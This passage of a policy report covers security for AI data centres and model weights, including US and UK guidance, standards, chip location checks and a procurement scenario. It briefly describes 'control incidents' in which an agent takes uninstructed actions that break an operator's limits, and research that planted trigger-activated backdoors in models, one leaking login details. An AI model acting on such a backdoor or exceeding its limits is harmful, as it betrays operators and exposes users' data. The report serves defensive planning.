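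Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* stresses that developers can choose whether to join the partnerships. The memorandum provides no money of its own. The 120 days ended on 3 October. Because the partnerships can do much of their work in secret, outsiders may find it hard to tell how many companies have joined or what help they get.

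Trump set the same deadline for two documents that could eventually affect commercial data centres: a set of basic AI security practices for defence and intelligence agencies, and a set of test methods that includes ways to check high-security AI systems. If the agencies publish the basic practices, private operators could adopt them too. The agencies may keep some of the test methods classified, which would leave an ordinary operator unable to show that it had passed the tests. Trump also ordered a plan within 90 days for secure government computing facilities and an AI test range, subject to funding from Congress.

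Trump did not address the memorandum to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Leaving CAISI out could be harmful, because it has experience testing frontier models securely. In practice the bodies do work together, and CAISI drew on that experience in October's joint guidance on AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Operators can use that guidance when they design a data centre. The agencies told them to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes frequently. They recommended machines that staff use once and then discard, and a monitored gateway that lets agents reach only listed addresses. They also distinguished an attack on an AI system from a *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. National Law Review explains that the agencies do not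 treat the agent as the primary cause if an outsider plants instructions that make it copy the weights. Operators therefore need to plan for both attacks and control incidents, perhaps with separate teams to look for intruders and for faults in their own model.

The two governments also share information about flaws in ordinary software, which AI data centres also run. The American clearinghouse for such flaws may lack money, because the Treasury did not specifically request funds for it for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. In Britain, a central monitoring service helped cut the time public bodies take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, the AI minister said in October. Officials had also used frontier models to find more than 400 flaws in public sector systems and then repaired them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The same method could help an AI data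 centre, but the operator would have to trust the model with details of the centre's defences.

### From advice to a standard

In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA published guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines advised developers on design, development, deployment and operation. In January 2025 the British science ministry published a voluntary code of practice with 13 principles. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code that spring, and in January 2026 it announced a full European standard, EN 304 223.

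Each step made the advice easier to check. An auditor can mark a standard's requirements as met or missed, which is harder to do with general advice such as a guideline to take care with suppliers. National standards bodies also have to approve a European standard, which gives it more weight in a contract. The standard is still voluntary unless a law or a buyer requires it. It sets a baseline for AI systems in general, well below what a developer would need against foreign intelligence agencies.

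The NCSC and the science ministry did most of the British work on these documents. The AI Security Institute (AISI) took on a larger role in October 2026 with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), after the prime minister had promised in September to work towards principles and standards for secure development. The paper argues that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model, and that several existing practices have not kept up. AISI hopes to work with companies and other technical bodies to develop practices that could later inform formal standards, and does not want to impose requirements.

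A formal standard would take too long. Going from the 2023 guidelines to the European standard took 26 months, and at that pace a standard based on AISI's paper would appear around December 2028. AISI's advice will therefore have to be effective without a formal standard behind it, and developers may adopt the cheap parts and ignore the rest. AISI could discourage this by publishing which companies follow each practice, but it depends on those companies for access to their models.

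Institutes have some advantages in this work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points to their technical staff, their international contacts and their ability to bring a country's AI experts together. It considers three possible groups: the countries that signed a 2024 declaration in Seoul, a group that also includes China, and one open to all countries. The first, a small group of allies, is the most practical for securing AI computing, because governments will not explain their best defences to the states they want to keep out. A wider group could still agree on simple measures such as signing model files.

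The United States is working on a security standard for AI data centres, which the White House had called for in its AI Action Plan. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a first draft published in July 2026, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers. NIST describes it as a joint effort of its Information Technology Laboratory and CAISI. The comparison is a sensible start, because both link thousands of processors and NIST has already studied the threats to supercomputers. But an AI service may have millions of users its operator doesn't know, which is unusual for a scientific centre.

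The draft analyses threats and gaps, and *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that it also proposes basic security measures. The public could comment until 25 September. Operators can't yet be certified against the draft because it is an analysis, not a finished set of requirements. More detailed rules may follow. The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) included a CAISI talk on a framework for a data centre standard, a RAND talk on a standard for SL3, and a talk by Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force on protection against the strongest states.

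Until then, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting with NIST's existing controls for its most sensitive category of ordinary government systems. Operators would then record where AI chips' fast connections and management networks need different protection. The foundation also found that, outside classified sites, existing data centre standards rarely deal adequately with *emanations*, stray signals from equipment that a nearby spy can read.

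Someone also has to check compliance, and RAND sets out four possible models. The government could enforce standards on high-risk developers, or it could authorise developers to sell to federal agencies. Alternatively, an industry group could certify its members, or companies could regulate themselves with more government help. Authorisation for federal sales looks the easiest to introduce, because a buyer can set conditions without regulating the whole industry. However, a developer could secure the systems it sells to the government and leave its internal research models, which may be more dangerous, under looser rules.

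### Chips, locations and customers

Trade departments control advanced chips partly for economic and military reasons that have little to do with securing a model. But their rules also limit what a thief can do with stolen weights, and can give data centres a reason to improve their defences.

The Biden administration tried to use the second effect in January 2025, when it issued a rule that would have made chips easier to obtain for foreign data centres that met security standards. The rule would also have controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Commerce Department also relaxed its policy on sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, and began to judge applications case by case rather than refusing them by default. Its conditions included tests by an independent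 American laboratory and checks by the Chinese buyer on who uses the chips remotely.

Chip limits do little to stop a thief from running a single copy of a stolen model. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight chips has 1,128 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes, so it would just fit. No export rule can reliably keep a single server away from a foreign intelligence service. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The limits work better against someone who wants to run thousands of copies or train a successor to the stolen model.

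Location checks are meant to show whether exported chips have moved. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. The limit would be 750 kilometres even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds to reply through fibre.

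The method can prove that a chip is near a server, but a late reply does not prove that the chip has moved, because a slow connection can also delay the reply. It also can't distinguish between nearby cities on either side of a border, such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen. A smuggler can disconnect the chip from the internet, or try to extract its key and use it to reply from somewhere else. Still, inspectors know where to go if 1,000 chips from one shipment stop replying on the same day.

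The White House recommended exploring location checks on chips in its AI Action Plan, and Nvidia has built optional software that performs them. The checks cost little if existing chips need only new software, but a lot if manufacturers have to redesign the chips. Customers worry about privacy and control. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its chips, which the company denied having. A location check need not include a shutdown function, and governments should keep the two separate, because a hacker who gained access to the shutdown function could disable many data centres at once. The server could also record only whether a chip is within the permitted distance, which would reveal less about the customer.

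Even if a chip stays where it should be, someone who should not have access to it can rent it over the internet. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

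There is a good case for identity checks, since banks already do something similar and a cloud company can see who is paying for a very large cluster. But the checks would cost small providers more relative to their sales, require companies to store sensitive documents, and push some customers to providers in other countries. A determined buyer can also evade them by using a front company. Confidential computing, which keeps a cloud company from reading an honest developer's weights, also keeps it from noticing that another customer is running a stolen model. Cloud companies could reduce this problem by asking for attestation of the model's fingerprint before renting out a very large cluster, though even a slight change to the stolen weights would defeat a simple comparison.

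Institutes could help with the technical side of both kinds of check. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, suggested in October that the country might use its history in chip design to develop *AI verification*, the new field of checking that AI systems comply with rules.

### Buying a frontier model for a domestic data centre

Suppose the British government wants to use an American frontier model to summarise confidential files and insists on running it in a British data centre. The developer worries about losing the model's weights, while the government worries about the security of its files and about depending on a foreign company. No single certificate covers both sets of concerns, so the government should collect evidence from several parties before it signs a contract.

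| Evidence to demand | From whom | What it leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|
| A signed fingerprint of the weights | Developer | That nobody tampered with the model before signing |
| Records of who trained, changed and approved the model | Developer | That the records are complete |
| Attestation from every server before it receives a key | Operator, using the chipmaker's hardware | Resistance to someone with physical access |
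| A measured limit on outgoing data | Operator, checked by outside testers | That no answers contain hidden data |
| An audit against EN 304 223 or NIST's strictest ordinary controls | Independent auditor | Protection of equipment that is specific to AI |
| Results of a full attack exercise | Vetted outside team, with advice from the NCSC | Resistance to the strongest states |
| Tests of the exact version for sale | AISI | The behaviour of later versions |
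| A contract on keys, updates and withdrawal | Developer | What another government might order the developer to do |

The government needs the first two rows as well as AISI's tests because a model can behave well in tests and still contain a backdoor. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery planted one in an open model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the input contained the trigger, the model revealed a project's login details. Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted another backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In a model with a trillion parameters, that share would be 200 million. Even with that many changed, testers would have to guess the trigger to see any effect.

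A signature reveals any change made to the file after the developer signs it. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise companies to confirm where a model came from before testing how it behaves, and to record a missing signature as an open risk. But a signature does not reveal a backdoor that a dishonest employee planted before signing, so the government also needs the training records.

The contract on keys will probably cause the most argument. A developer that holds the decryption keys can stop a copied model from starting anywhere else, but it can also stop the government's own model. Trump addressed this danger in Memorandum 11 by telling American agencies to make sure that no company can disable or change an AI system they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. A British ministry has the same interest, but it also faces the risk that another order like the one Anthropic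 received in June could force a developer to withhold keys or updates, even from a data centre in Britain.

The developer and the government could divide the keys so that both are needed to start the model on a new server, while servers already in use keep running without further permission. This protects the developer against copying and gives the ministry time to find a replacement if supplies stop. But the developer also can't quickly withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, so the ministry would have to promise to switch it off when AISI or the NCSC advises this.

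The ministry also has to decide how to handle updates, because each one changes the fingerprint and AISI's earlier tests may no longer apply. If the developer sends a new version every month and testing takes two weeks, the ministry will spend about half its time running a version that the developer has already replaced. It could accept urgent security fixes after a short check and save full tests for larger changes.

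Even with everything in the table in place, the government would have no proof that the data centre could resist a determined foreign state. It should assume that such an attack might succeed and keep its most sensitive files out of the system. For routine documents, an open-weight model may be the better choice. It would probably be some months behind the best closed models, and the ministry would have to add its own safeguards and check the model file's signature. But nobody would need to guard the weights against theft, since anyone can download them, and no developer or foreign government could take them back.
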